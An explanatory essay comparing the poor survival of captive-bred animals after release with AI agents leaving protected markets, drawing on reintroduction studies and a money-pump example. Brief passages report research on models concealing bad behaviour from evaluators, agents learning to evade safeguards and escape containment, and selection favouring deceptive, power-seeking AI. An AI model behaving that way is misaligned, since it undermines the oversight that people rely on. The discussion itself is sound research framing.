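# Why captive-bred animals die after release, and what this suggests about AI agents leaving protected markets

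## What does the comparison between released animals and AI agents claim?

Conservation programmes breed endangered animals in captivity and release them where the species used to live, but many of the animals die soon afterwards. In March 2007, biologists released 20 pygmy rabbits that had lived in human care since birth into the sagebrush of central Washington State. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Recovery Plan for the Columbia Basin* (2013) reports that mortality was very high over the first several weeks and that biologists believe no rabbit survived. The release failed largely because raptors and coyotes killed the rabbits, according to the news service Inside Science.

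Captivity is a plausible part of the explanation. In a review of the population, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2010) judged that habituation to captive conditions had probably left some rabbits less able to survive in the wild. But the 2007 release can't show this on its own, because all 20 rabbits came from captivity and there was no wild-born group to compare them with. The captive stock had also suffered from severe inbreeding, which breeders had tried to repair by crossing it with rabbits from Idaho. When releases resumed in 2011, the programme changed several things at once. According to *Columbia Basin Pygmy Rabbit Reintroduction and Genetic Management Plan 2019* (Gallie and Hayes, 2020), it moved breeding into large enclosures in the rabbits' own habitat, brought in 112 wild adults from other states and released 2,035 rabbits by 2019, about a hundred times as many as in 2007.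 One site then held an estimated 150 to 250 adults, but at another, a release of 479 rabbits in 2015 failed to establish a population. The rabbits therefore illustrate the problem well but are weak evidence about its cause.

Biologists call such a release a reintroduction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN)'s *Guidelines for Reintroductions and Other Conservation Translocations* (2013) define it as an intentional release in a part of a species' indigenous range where the species has disappeared, with the aim of founding a new wild population. Reintroduction is one kind of conservation translocation, which is any deliberate move of animals from one place to another for conservation. Under the guidelines, moving an animal into a managed pen is not a release if crowding, feeding or breeding there differ significantly from conditions in the natural habitat, because those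 differences change which animals do well.

Many animals that conservationists move have never been caged. They come from havens, which are islands or fenced reserves where people keep predators out. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, an Australian research programme, noted that the term had lacked a clear definition, although people often used it for both islands and fenced areas. Havens matter to the argument because their animals find their own food and mates, much as wild animals do, but are protected from predators, as captive-bred animals are.

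### The argument in four steps

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps on a user's behalf, for example by finding a supplier, haggling over the price and paying. Suppose that such an agent learns its trade in a protected market, one whose operator screens traders, blocks fraud or refunds losses, so that the agent's mistakes cost it little. Later it moves to a market with hostile traders. These are buyers or sellers, human or AI, that try to profit from another agent's errors. The comparison holds that the agent may fare as the rabbits did, and the reasoning goes like this:

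1. Protection makes missing defences cheap.
2. The defences then fail to form, or they disappear.
3. Nothing inside the protected place reveals this.
4. The losses come when the protection ends.

Cautious animals eat less because they lose feeding time watching for predators and give up whatever food grows on risky ground. In *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* (2015), Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic point out that caution brings no benefit where there are no predators, and may vanish quickly. They attribute the loss to relaxed selection, the weakening of the pressure that kept a trait common. Caution has drawbacks for an AI agent too. Checking a seller's record takes time and computing power, and a suspicious agent will sometimes turn down a good deal from an honest seller. If the operator reimburses every loss, the suspicious agent may well do worse than the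 trusting one.

The second step can happen within one lifetime or over generations. Scientists told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser for *More alala to be set free as Hawaiian crow soars* (2018) that crows from a captive flock had never met a predator or been able to learn from parents or peers what to fear. Their defences therefore had no chance to develop. Over generations, animals can also adapt genetically to captivity. According to *Increasing generations in captivity is associated with increased vulnerability of Tasmanian devils*, this can take just a few years and can leave animals well suited to captivity but poorly suited to the wild. The paper links more generations in captivity to greater vulnerability to cars, which suggests that the harm need not be limited to predators.

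Some evidence suggests that the second step is not limited to living animals. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes simulated prey that evolved for about 19,500 generations, some populations with simulated predators and some without. The prey that evolved with predators made more use of their sensors and tried a much wider range of movements. When prey from different points in this history were placed with predators from the middle of it, the predators attacked the most naive prey at the highest rate and the most evolved prey at the lowest. These prey were very simple programs, far simpler than a language model, and the populations without predators started out naive and mostly stayed so. The experiment is therefore relevant to defences that never form, but it provides little evidence about the loss of existing ones.

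Step three needs careful wording. Animals in a haven can appear to be thriving. Moseby and colleagues describe populations that grow until they have eaten the food supply, after which managers have to feed or cull them. A manager who only counted animals would see success until then. Ordinary signs of health can mislead even after release. Conservationists released five of the Hawaiian crows on 14 December 2016 and saw them doing well and eating from feeders, but three were dead within two weeks, according to the Hawaii Department of Land and Natural Resources' *Released ‘Alalā Brought Back Into Protective Aviary After Losses* (2016). Hawks had killed two of the three. The operator of a protected market would be misled in much the same way if it tracked only completed sales and complaints.

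The claim that "nothing reveals this" is defensible only if it means that the normal running of a protected place does not reveal the weakness. Someone has to test for it deliberately, as when a keeper shows an animal a stuffed hawk or an operator stages a fraud. Even that may not be enough. Huang, Payne and colleagues warn in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that agents in charge of real transactions can have weaknesses that traditional safety testing struggles to capture fully.

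The last step depends on which dangers are present after release. *Tailoring Release Protocols to Individual Species and Sites* describes an Australian reserve without the mammal predators to which bilbies, small burrowing marsupials, are most vulnerable. The researchers detected no difference between the death rates of captive and wild bilbies there. In the same study, captive-bred stick-nest rats died at higher rates than wild-bred ones. The captive-bred rats chose poorer shelter, and birds of prey, which no fence had kept out, killed many of them. Lacking a defence harms an animal only when it meets the danger that the defence protects against. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that moves from one well-policed market to another should lose nothing, however gullible it has become.

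### What the market protects against

The comparison concerns four kinds of market protection. Identity checks tie each trader to a known person or firm, so a cheat can't simply come back under a new name. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Refunds give buyers their money back after a bad purchase. The market's operator can also remove fraudulent sellers.

Identity checks and removals work like the fence around a haven, because they make an agent less likely to meet a hostile trader. Refunds don't prevent the meeting, but they return the money the agent lost. They have no real counterpart in conservation, because an animal killed by a predator can't be brought back. Escrow stops a seller from taking the payment without delivering, which gives dishonest sellers less reason to turn up and so also makes such meetings less likely.

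Parts of this machinery already exist for AI agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It handles payments that agents start, and it relies on "mandates", cryptographically signed records of what the user has authorised. A mandate helps to settle whether the user agreed to a payment, but not whether the seller was honest or who bears the loss if the seller was not. A market can therefore have excellent identity checks and still leave its agents exposed to bad deals.

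### The money pump

The question also comes from a well-known argument in the theory of AI agents, which holds that competition pushes agents toward consistent preferences because others can exploit agents with inconsistent ones. The standard example is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with the goods it started with and less money.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a hostile trader offers it three swaps in turn.

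| Swap | Why the agent accepts | Total loss, no refunds | Total loss, full refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | $1 | $0 |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | $2 | $0 |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | $3 | $0 |

After three swaps the agent holds A again and has lost $3. The trader can then start over. If the market refunds each swap, the agent loses nothing and keeps its circular preferences.

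Suppose a share *q* of traders are hostile and will run the agent once round the circle, and the operator refunds a share *r* of each loss. The agent then loses an average of 3*q*(1 − *r*) dollars per trader it meets. An agent with consistent preferences loses nothing to this trick, so this amount is the whole advantage of being consistent, and the only one competition can act on. With one hostile trader in ten and no refunds, the advantage is 30 cents per meeting. Refunds of 90% cut it to 3 cents. It falls to zero if the operator keeps out every hostile trader (*q* = 0) or refunds every loss (*r* = 1). Once the agent leaves for a market without these protections, the advantage immediately returns to 30 cents, and hostile traders can increase it by running the agent round the circle more than once.

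If the operator takes the refund back from the trader, the pump earns nothing and the trader has no reason to continue. If the operator pays for the refund itself, the trader still makes $3 a round, and the operator will eventually want to get rid of the trader. In both cases, no one could tell from the agent's wealth that anything is wrong.

So the argument for consistency shows only that an inconsistent agent is open to exploitation, since an agent that sees the third swap coming can refuse the first. The argument also works only if someone is willing and able to exploit the inconsistency, and if the losses then lead a developer to retrain the agent, lead users to drop it, or leave it without money. Both conditions may well hold in an open market, but a protected market is designed to remove one or the other.

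Researchers disagree about how strongly competition will shape AI agents. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that pressure among corporations and militaries will favour agents that deceive and gain power. His concern is selfishness and loss of human control, not consistency, but both arguments rely on competition to eliminate the losers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposite view, that people select AI systems for usefulness, which favours systems that are submissive and eager to please. If that is right, protected markets are more worrying. Users who get their money back have little to complain about, so selection by satisfied users would not remove the weakness, and eagerness to please would be a disadvantage when negotiating with a swindler.

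### What an analogy can do

Biologists write about released animals and computer scientists about agents in markets, but there seems to be no published work that compares captive-bred animals leaving captivity with AI agents leaving protected markets. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) comes closest, likening AI models under evaluation to prey that hide from predators. Prey can evolve camouflage without knowing that they are hiding, and a model could likewise come to conceal bad behaviour from its evaluators without intending to. The paper claims only a structural similarity and does not attribute mental states or survival drives to the model. It describes pressure creating a defence that people do not want, whereas the lack of pressure in a protected market gradually weakens a defence that people would want.

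*Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares AI agents with bacterial colonies and with insurgents, and treats the places where such analogies break down as part of the research. For instance, useful strategies can spread between agents through text and code without common descent, and AI agents, unlike bacteria, can reason about the future. The paper also warns that an agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards and escapes containment can learn how to get around such safeguards. Hostile traders in open markets may therefore be getting practice that agents in protected markets do not get.

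An analogy like this can suggest mechanisms to look for and experiments to run, but it can't prove what will happen to AI agents. An agent might learn caution from another source, such as the many accounts of fraud in its training text, and the deaths of released animals can't show whether it has. An experiment could train two copies of one agent in the same market, one with refunds and the other without, and then expose both to the same hostile traders. The simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built would be suitable because researchers can add refunds to it without rebuilding the agents. If the two copies lost equally often, that would be evidence against the second step of the argument for agents of that kind.

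## How do captive-bred animals fare after release?

Most captive-born carnivores that biologists released in the 1990s and early 2000s did not survive. The standard figures come from *The effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores* (Jule, Leaver and Lea, 2008), which reviewed 45 projects and 17 species, including tigers, wolves, brown bears and otters. In these projects, 32% of 983 captive-bred animals survived, compared with 53% of 1,169 wild-born animals that people had caught and moved.

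Earlier reviews assessed whether whole projects succeeded. Kristen Jule explains in Current Conservation's *revisiting the effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores* that her team counted surviving animals instead, because a project's success is a subjective judgement. But survival is also ambiguous, because monitoring lasted from 6 to 18 months and some animals had to stay alive three times as long as others to count as survivors.

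To average 50 survivors at these survival rates, a programme must release about 157 captive-born carnivores (50 ÷ 0.32) but only 95 wild-born ones (50 ÷ 0.53). A programme that releases 157 captive-born animals will still fall short of 50 survivors almost half the time. For a 90% chance of reaching 50, it would need to release about 180, and more if the animals tend to die in groups, as they might when a predator finds the release site.

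### What kills them

Owen (2008) reports in *Most Captive-Born Predators Die If Released* that people caused more than half of the deaths in the review, for instance by hitting animals with cars or shooting them. Wild-born animals can die in these ways too, so these deaths don't show that captivity was to blame. But Jule told Owen that captive-born animals lack fear of humans and that bolder animals are more likely to die, so captivity may well have contributed. Starvation is clearer evidence of captivity's effect, because it was more common among captive-born animals than wild-born ones. The captive-born animals also fell ill more easily.

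If people do much of the killing, working with local people could prevent some of it. *Incorporating human dimensions is associated with better wildlife translocation outcomes* (Serota, Barker and colleagues, 2023) examined 305 projects and found that only 42% had any goals concerning local people, such as education or help with conflicts over wildlife. The projects with such goals had better results for the animals, but they may also have had more money or better managers, so the goals may explain only part of the difference.

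Captive-bred small carnivores can fall prey to other predators after release. Conservation Evidence's *Release captive-bred individuals to re-establish or boost populations in native range*, a collection of study summaries, describes the release of 172 captive-born European mink on the Estonian island of Hiiumaa. Only 88 were still alive after 80 days, and predators such as foxes, dogs and birds of prey caused three quarters of the deaths.

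### Has the gap closed?

Newer releases look much better. *Evaluating the performance of conservation translocations in large carnivores across the world* (Thomas, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2023) covers 297 large carnivores of 18 species that people moved between 2007 and 2021. It counted an animal as a success if it was still alive in the wild after six months, and 64% of the captive-born animals met that standard, compared with 70% of the wild-born ones. The gap had shrunk from 21 percentage points to 6. At these rates, getting 50 survivors would mean releasing 79 captive-born animals or 72 wild-born ones.

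The researchers attribute the higher success rate mainly to better practice. Seth Thomas, writing in The Conversation, mentions improved guidelines and advances in wildlife monitoring since 2007. He also reports that 82% of animals given time to get used to the release site survived, compared with 60% of those given none. His co-author Miha Krofel, in a statement from the University of Oxford (2023), said that tracking tags let managers learn from past releases. These explanations are reasonable, but the study did not test them against the older data. Krofel also called tracking the main reason the team could measure the higher success rate. If older projects counted missing animals as dead, some of the improvement comes from more accurate counting.

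The two reviews are also only loosely comparable. The newer study included only carnivores of at least 15 kg, which excludes six of Jule's 17 species, and smaller carnivores have more predators. It also measured survival only to six months. If its captive-born animals had kept dying at the same rate, 64% survival would have fallen to 41% after a year and 26% after 18 months, no better than the old figures. But deaths often slow after the first weeks. Among 71 captive-born gazelles in Saudi Arabia, 13% died in the first month, and the rest then had a 78% annual survival rate, according to Conservation Evidence. The shorter follow-up therefore probably explains some of the higher survival, but not all of it. It does little to explain the narrower gap between captive-born and wild-born animals, because the same calculation gives wild-born animals 49% survival after a year, a gap of 8 points.

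The more serious problem with the narrower gap is its small sample of 70 captive-born and 146 wild-born carnivores. With so few animals, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20-point advantage for the wild-born animals to a 7-point advantage for the captive-born ones. The old gap of 21 points is just outside that range.

The study's statistical model hints at a larger gap. After adjusting for age, sex, fencing and the manner of release, its coefficient for captive birth is −1.54 on a logarithmic scale. This would mean that captive-born animals have about 79% lower odds of success, where odds are the number of survivors divided by the number of failures. The paper reports a factor of 1.5, apparently because it did not convert the coefficient to odds. I would not rely on the 79% figure, because the interval around it runs from almost no difference to 95% lower odds, and the paper's text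 and table disagree about which animals the coefficient describes.

### Captivity or the move?

Some of the deaths would occur even if captivity did no harm. Wild animals suffer stress, hunger, thirst and fear when people trap and transport them, according to *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare*. After release they are on unfamiliar ground, and many wander far from the site. *Can evolutionary theories of dispersal and senescence predict postrelease survival* treats low survival and this wandering as common problems of translocations in general. It adds that captive-bred animals often die at higher rates because they have less experience finding food and shelter and facing threats in the wild.

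To measure the effect of captivity, biologists have to compare captive-born with wild-born animals after moving both. Measuring the effect of the move itself requires comparing relocated wild-born animals with others that stayed where they were. The argument about protected markets depends on the first comparison because it is about the effect of protection, not of the move.

Jule and colleagues compared released captive-bred and wild-caught animals, but mostly from different projects in different places. Programmes often use captive-bred animals because too few wild ones are left, so the captive-bred group may include more species that were already in trouble. Releasing both groups together avoids this problem. Conservation Evidence summarises several such releases, as well as a study comparing captive-born marmots with marmots living in the wild.

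| Animals and period | Captive-born, moved | Wild-born, moved | Wild-born, not moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift foxes in Alberta, nine months | 7% | 43% | no data |
| European otters in Sweden, one year | 42% | 79% | no data |
| Vancouver Island marmots, per year | 61% | no data | 85% |

Being born and growing up in captivity seems to harm animals more than spending time there. Biologists released 27 captive-born and 28 wild-born foxes at the same time, and nine months later at least two captive-born and twelve wild-born foxes were alive. The wild-born foxes did better even though they, too, had been in captivity, having been caught four to seven months before the release. Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in large carnivores. Among wild-born animals, 72% of those that had spent more than ten days in captivity survived, about the same share as the rest.

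Captive-bred otters survived as well as wild-born ones when biologists released them within 48 days of separating them from their mothers. Of these otters, 80% survived, compared with only 13% of those released after 49 to 98 days. The groups were small (25 captive-bred otters and 11 wild-born ones), and all the captive-bred otters descended from two females, so inbreeding may have played a part. But if the difference is real, how young animals are handled in captivity can matter as much as captivity itself. Captive birth also doesn't always lower survival. In Italy, captive-born Apennine chamois survived in similar numbers to wild-caught ones.

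The marmot comparison can't separate the effects of captivity from those of being moved, because the captive-born animals had experienced both and the wild ones neither. A much larger analysis, *The fitness consequences of wildlife conservation translocations* (Gross, Wilson and Wolak, 2023), has a similar problem. It pooled 821 comparisons between moved animals and wild residents of the same species, covering 101 species. The moved animals had 64% lower odds of outperforming the residents.

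The 64% is a reduction in odds, not the share of moved animals that died. If 80% of residents survive a year, their odds of survival are 4 to 1. Odds 64% lower are 1.44 to 1, so 59% of the moved animals survive. If only half of the residents survive, the same reduction leaves 26% of the moved animals alive. Also, only 349 of the comparisons were about survival. The others concerned growth, body condition, movement or reproduction.

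By the paper's count, 599 of the 821 comparisons involved wild animals that had moved without spending time in captivity, so the 64% does not measure the effect of captivity either. Animals from captivity and from the wild did about equally badly compared with residents, which suggests that the move itself accounts for much of the disadvantage.

That conclusion is uncertain. Gross and colleagues warn that many studies reported the animals' captive histories poorly, and that some supposedly wild residents, especially fish, may have had captive ancestors. Either problem could hide an effect of captivity. Fish accounted for 342 of the comparisons and mammals for only 91, so the result is a weak guide to foxes and otters. When the researchers left out 56 extreme results, the plausible range for the overall effect included no difference.

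Animals can even do well after being moved. *Translocations contribute to population rescue in an imperiled woodpecker* reports that red-cockaded woodpeckers brought to Avon Park survived and bred better than local birds with no translocated ancestors. However, the local population was in trouble, so the standard for comparison was low.

### From survivors to a population

To found a population, released animals must breed, not just survive for six months. Thomas and colleagues recorded reproductive behaviour in only 37% of their carnivores, even though they counted associating with the opposite sex as reproductive behaviour. They think the true share was higher. Animals can also survive well without reproducing. Gross and colleagues cite a study of desert tortoises in which moved animals survived about as well as residents over four years, but the moved males fathered none of the 92 young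 whose fathers the researchers could identify.

Success rates for whole projects depend heavily on who defines success. Thomas and colleagues list earlier reviews of vertebrate translocations with overall rates between 26% and 67%. The range is wider for captive animals. *The endangered brain* cites an old review that found success rates of 13% for projects that released captive animals and 31% for those that released wild ones, and a newer analysis that found about 88% for both.

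In *Lessons from a century of conservation translocations*, Morris, Brook and colleagues found that whether captive or wild animals did better after release depended on the measure used. They collected 514 translocations of land vertebrates and rated as many as they could as successes or failures, based largely on the projects' own reports. By this measure, 76% of captive-animal releases succeeded, compared with 70% of wild-animal releases. But when they calculated population growth for the 87 translocations with usable counts, populations from captive stock shrank on average, while those from wild stock grew.

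Morris and colleagues suspect that people who have invested heavily in captive breeding judge the outcome more leniently. Some projects had claimed success based only on high early survival. The growth figures also have weaknesses, because they varied enormously between projects and most of the shrinking populations came from programmes that had lasted two years or less. Even so, population counts are less open to lenient judgement than claims of success, and by that measure wild stock did better.

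A released population can last despite heavy losses. Between 1998 and 2002, biologists released 123 captive-reared swift foxes on the Blackfeet Indian Reservation in Montana. A year after the last release there were 62 foxes, about half the number released, even though the foxes had been breeding. Two years later there were 93, because births exceeded losses even though coyotes and birds of prey were still killing foxes.

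In Australia, the predators at the release site can matter more than anything about the animals. *The characteristics and success of vertebrate translocations within Australia 2009* (Short, 2010) covers 380 translocations of 102 species. An earlier review, *Reintroduction of macropods* (Short, Bradshaw and colleagues, 1992), covers kangaroos, wallabies and their relatives. In that review, eight of 12 populations on islands without introduced predators lasted more than five years, compared with none of six on islands with such predators and two of ten on the mainland.

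In *Predation Determines the Outcome of 10 Reintroduction Attempts in Arid South Australia*, Moseby, Read and colleagues (2011) judged that four mammal species had been successfully reintroduced to a reserve whose fence kept out cats and foxes. Two of the four, bilbies and burrowing bettongs, were also released outside the fence, but those releases failed because of predation.

Reducing the number of predators may not be enough to protect released animals. *Success criteria not met, but valuable information gained* describes a release of tammar wallabies in a park where managers had controlled foxes for years. Two thirds of the wallabies with tracking collars died within a year, and foxes killed most of them. The paper advises managers to consider whether the animals they release have any experience of predators. That advice applies equally to zoo animals and to wild-born animals from a fox-free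 island.

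## Which skills do animals fail to learn in captivity?

A zoo animal and a wild-born animal from a fox-free island may know equally little about foxes, but for different reasons. The zoo animal has never met predators during its own life. This is lifetime isolation, which biologists call ontogenetic isolation. If its recent ancestors lived among foxes, it has probably inherited the capacity to deal with them and lacks only the experience. The island animal may descend from many generations that never met a fox, and this evolutionary isolation can erode the inherited capacity too.

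Griffin, Blumstein and Evans (2000), in *Training Captive-Bred or Translocated Animals to Avoid Predators*, used this distinction to predict which animals people could teach. They point out that some defences need no experience. Noctuid moths react to the sound of a hunting bat the first time they hear it, because the right pitch and loudness trigger the reaction automatically. Captivity therefore doesn't deprive moths of any experience they need for this defence. Most other defences depend at least partly on experience.

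Young rhesus monkeys learned to fear snakes after watching videos of their mothers reacting fearfully to snakes, but they did not learn to fear a plastic flower when experimenters paired it with the same kind of reaction. They seem to have inherited a readiness to learn to fear snakes. A monkey that never sees another monkey frightened by a snake may keep that readiness all its life without acquiring the fear.

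### Avoiding predators and escaping them

Animals defend themselves against predators through avoidance and response. Avoidance makes an encounter less likely and relies on indirect signs of danger. For instance, an animal may feed close to cover or eat less on bright moonlit nights. Response begins once the animal detects a predator, and includes fleeing, hiding and giving alarm calls.

Captive-bred animals can often perform a response without knowing when to use it. Griffin and colleagues describe young masked bobwhites, a kind of quail, that biologists were preparing for release. After exposure to dogs, the birds quickly learned when to hide, when to freeze and when to burst into flight.

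A failed defence can fail at different points. Banks and Dickman (2007), in *Alien predation and the effects of multiple levels of prey naiveté*, proposed three levels of prey naïveté towards predators that people have introduced from elsewhere. Moseby and colleagues summarise them as follows:

1. The prey does not recognise the predator as dangerous.
2. The prey recognises the danger but responds in the wrong way.
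3. The prey recognises the danger and responds suitably, but the predator is the better hunter.

Tasmanian bandicoots, small marsupials that lived without dogs or cats until the 19th century, are an example of the first level. According to *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, residents were about as likely to see bandicoots or their droppings in backyards with dogs or cats as in backyards without, although more than 25 residents reported that their pets had killed bandicoots. Bandicoots on the Australian mainland, where dingoes have hunted for thousands of years, do avoid dogs.

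The bandicoots' problem is evolutionary, but lifetime isolation can produce the same failures. Captivity can cause the second level directly, because an animal that has only fled across a small pen may learn to stop running too soon. The third level should be less common when captive-bred animals return to the predators their ancestors coped with, unless captivity has left them physically unfit. Carthey and Blumstein (2018) later combined the three levels with a prey species' past experience of predators to predict whether the species would persist in 11 kinds of encounter.

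Animals raised in captivity can sometimes still recognise predators, as Blumstein et al. (2006) found in captive-reared Vancouver Island marmots. The low survival of captive-born marmots after release therefore probably has a cause other than failure to recognise predators.

### Learning to feed and to live in a group

Wild cheetah mothers give their cubs live prey to handle before the cubs can hunt for themselves. Arbon, Boogert and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals* that this may be a form of teaching. A cub can practise seizing and holding an animal that its mother has already caught, so it is less likely to lose a meal if it makes a mistake. A captive cub that gets all its food from keepers doesn't get this practice.

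The timing of such practice can matter. Black-footed ferrets learn to hunt from others more effectively as pups than when they are older. Black rats in Israeli pine plantations live on seeds they strip from pine cones. Pups readily learn the technique from their mothers, but adults that watch a skilled rat do not. If a skill has an early learning period like this, housing an untrained adult with experienced companions may be too late for it to learn.

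Group-living animals also have to learn how to use the group. When an animal stays close to others, more animals are watching for predators, and an alarm call can warn it of one it has not seen. Animals can also learn what to fear from these calls. Infant squirrel monkeys learned to fear model predators that experimenters presented together with adult alarm calls. European blackbirds began to mob a model of a harmless honeyeater after seeing other blackbirds mob it, which shows that they can learn to treat something as dangerous entirely from the behaviour of others, even when it is harmless.

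These lessons depend on one another. An animal that wanders away from its group misses the others' warnings and the chance to learn from them. A group of only captive-bred animals may stay together but still have no member that knows that hawks are dangerous.

### The thick-billed parrots of Arizona

Thick-billed parrots feed mainly on pine seeds and live in flocks. They once ranged from Mexico into central Arizona, where hunters may have wiped them out. Snyder, Koenig and colleagues released 88 of the birds in Arizona's Chiricahua Mountains between 1986 and 1993 (*Thick-Billed Parrot Releases in Arizona*, 1994). Sixty-five were probably wild-born, and officials had confiscated most of these from smugglers. The other 23 were captive-bred, 16 of them raised by parrots and seven by hand.

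| Origin of the parrots | Number released | Alive after one month | Alive after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in the wild as adults | 65 | 72% | 67% |
| Caught in the wild as juveniles | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Captive-bred, raised by parrots | 16 | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Captive-bred, raised by hand | 7 | 0% | 0% |

The table adds up to 92 because the team released four of the wild-caught adults twice. The 67% survival rate leaves out 24 releases for which the team had no two-month data. If all 24 birds had died, the rate would fall to about 43%, still nearly seven times the rate for the parrot-raised birds.

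In the first releases, the wild-caught adults formed flocks at once and began eating cones from nearby trees. Many later migrated north for the summer, and one pair raised two young. In October 1987, the team released six hand-raised birds that had practiced with pine cones alongside wild-caught parrots for six months. None tried to flock or eat wild cones, and none kept a normal watch for predators.

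After two days, the team lured all six back with trays of food and recorded them as probable deaths from starvation. It also recaptured the seventh, which had shown no interest in joining a wild flock. The 0% figure for hand-raised birds is therefore a judgement about what would have happened without recapture, though the birds' behaviour makes it reasonable.

The fairest comparison comes from November 1991, when the team released eight wild-caught adults and ten captive-bred, parrot-raised birds together. A month later, five of the wild-caught birds were alive but only one of the captive-bred birds. Most of the captive-bred birds had scattered in the first few days, alone or in small, short-lived groups, and had starved or been killed by predators. Three stayed by the food at the release cages and gradually joined the wild-caught birds. Then a goshawk found the site, began attacking daily,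 and quickly killed all three, but only one of the five wild-caught birds.

Two details suggest that how a parrot fared after release depended on where it grew up. The four birds caught as juveniles had hatched in the wild, so inherited damage from captive breeding can't explain their failure. The team released them after about four years in captivity. Within three weeks, predators had killed three of them, and the team had recaptured the fourth, which was starving. By contrast, one male caught in the wild apparently retained what he knew through more than 30 years in captivity. He had been captive since 1956, but when the team released him in early 1989, he immediately joined a wild flock. He migrated with it that summer before a bird of prey killed him.

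Five birds are too few for a firm conclusion. The wild-caught adults had also already survived in the wild, while any less capable parrots of their generation had probably died before trappers could catch them. This selection, rather than learning, may explain some of the gap in survival, but it can't easily explain why the captive-bred birds failed to flock or feed.

Snyder and colleagues concluded that founding a population from captive-bred parrots might take thousands of birds. Young parrots need four to five months to become competent at handling pine cones, and the team warned that cutting enough cone-bearing branches to train that many birds could strip large areas of forest. According to Bird Recovery International (2014), the final recovery plan called for any release in the United States to use wild-caught birds from Mexico.

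### Why the birds looked ready

Before release, six captive-bred parrots raised by other parrots had become highly skilled at eating cones from cut branches, and they seemed to get on normally with wild-caught birds. Researchers released them directly into wild flocks and saw only two of the six feeding on the first day. The flocks tried to join the released birds, but the groups broke up within a day.

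Captivity had tested only part of each skill. The birds could open a cone, but people had always brought the cones to them, and after release the birds seemed to have trouble finding the right habitat. They had lived peacefully beside other parrots in a cage, but had never had to follow a flock across a mountain range. Hawks sometimes struck the cages, and the captive-bred birds could see experienced parrots react in alarm. But the wire stopped every attack, so a bird that ignored the hawk came to no harm.

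Good health was no better a guide. The four parrots caught as juveniles were all in excellent physical condition when the team released them. Steady food and veterinary care can keep an animal healthy even if it can't feed or defend itself, so checking its weight and plumage can't show whether it has those skills.

### When people stop seeming dangerous

Captivity can also teach animals habits that put them at risk after release. Animals that see people every day without coming to harm gradually stop reacting to them, a form of learning called habituation. This saves energy in an enclosure, because the animals don't flee from every keeper, but after release they may also fail to flee from a person with a gun.

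In *Cheetahs (Acinonyx jubatus) running the gauntlet*, Weise, Lemeris and colleagues (2015) followed cheetahs that they had released elsewhere after farmers in Namibia trapped them. The team had kept human contact to a minimum to try to preserve the cheetahs' fear of people. People caused half of the deaths, and cheetahs that had become more habituated to people were less likely to survive. The cheetahs were born in the wild, so captive birth was not the cause.

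The study can't show how much of the harm came from habituation itself. Of the 23 adults, the 14 classed as wild had spent at most 175 days in captivity, while the five classed as fully habituated had each spent more than 1,000. Three of those five had also lost their mothers before they were old enough to leave them, so they may have missed lessons in hunting as well. *A systematic review of factors affecting wildlife survival during rehabilitation and release* (Cope, McArthur and colleagues, 2022) notes that few studies have measured whether carers' precautions against habituation make a difference.

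### Can animals make up the missing lessons?

Griffin and colleagues predict that people can repair the effects of lifetime isolation more easily than those of evolutionary isolation. Animals do not have to learn to react defensively to a frightening event, for example by freezing or fleeing. If an animal meets a predator, or a model of one, at the same moment as something frightening, it can come to react to the predator in the same way. Lifetime isolation should leave these defensive reactions intact, so trainers may only need to teach the animal to associate the predator with fear.

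Animals whose ancestors were isolated from all predators may have lost the reactions as well. If fragments remain, a trainer could in principle build them into a working defence by rewarding successive small steps, as circus trainers do, but Griffin and colleagues consider this too slow to be practical. If nothing remains, they expect training to fail. The prospects are better for animals whose ancestors lost contact with only some predators, because these animals still have defences that may work against a new predator that hunts in a similar way.

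Repairing lifetime losses may also require teaching the lesson only once, because trained animals can serve as examples for untrained companions and for their own young, especially in social species and in species whose young depend on their parents for a long time.

Even so, some skills lost within an animal's lifetime are harder to restore than others. Teaching an animal to recognise a predator is simpler than teaching it where and when one is likely to appear, because a pen can't easily reproduce the signs of danger in open country. Age may matter too. Griffin and colleagues knew of no study on whether animals can learn about predators only when young, and they thought such a limit unlikely because it would leave adults unable to learn about new dangers. Feeding and flocking may be different, though. Among the parrot-raised birds in Arizona, all those older than 20 months did badly, and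 Snyder and colleagues suspected that they had passed the age at which they could develop essential skills.

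## How can protection breed wariness out of a population?

A population can lose one of its founders' defences in only a few years. The clearest case is the northern quoll, a carnivorous Australian marsupial about the size of a kitten. Quolls die when they eat cane toads, a poisonous species that people brought to Australia, and in 2003 the toads were spreading fast across the quolls' range. *Demographic evaluation of translocating the threatened northern quoll to two Australian islands* (Griffiths, Rankmore and colleagues, 2017) describes how biologists caught quolls just ahead of the toads and moved them to two toad-free islands. They released 45 on Astell Island, which covers 12.7 square kilometres, and 19 on the smaller Pobassoo Island. Some of these founders came from Kakadu National Park, where dingoes hunt quolls.

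Astell had no predators, and the 34 female quolls released there had become an estimated 3,640 by 2006. In 2015, biologists caught 29 Astell quolls for release in Kakadu. According to *Out of the frying pan* (2018), toads took only three days to kill almost all of the seven quolls that hadn't been trained to avoid them. The trained quolls lived longer, but dingoes killed many of them. The island quolls might have lost their fear of predators, but dingoes had also killed many quolls in Kakadu before, and they may hunt better where fire has damaged the landscape. The release alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

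### The scent test

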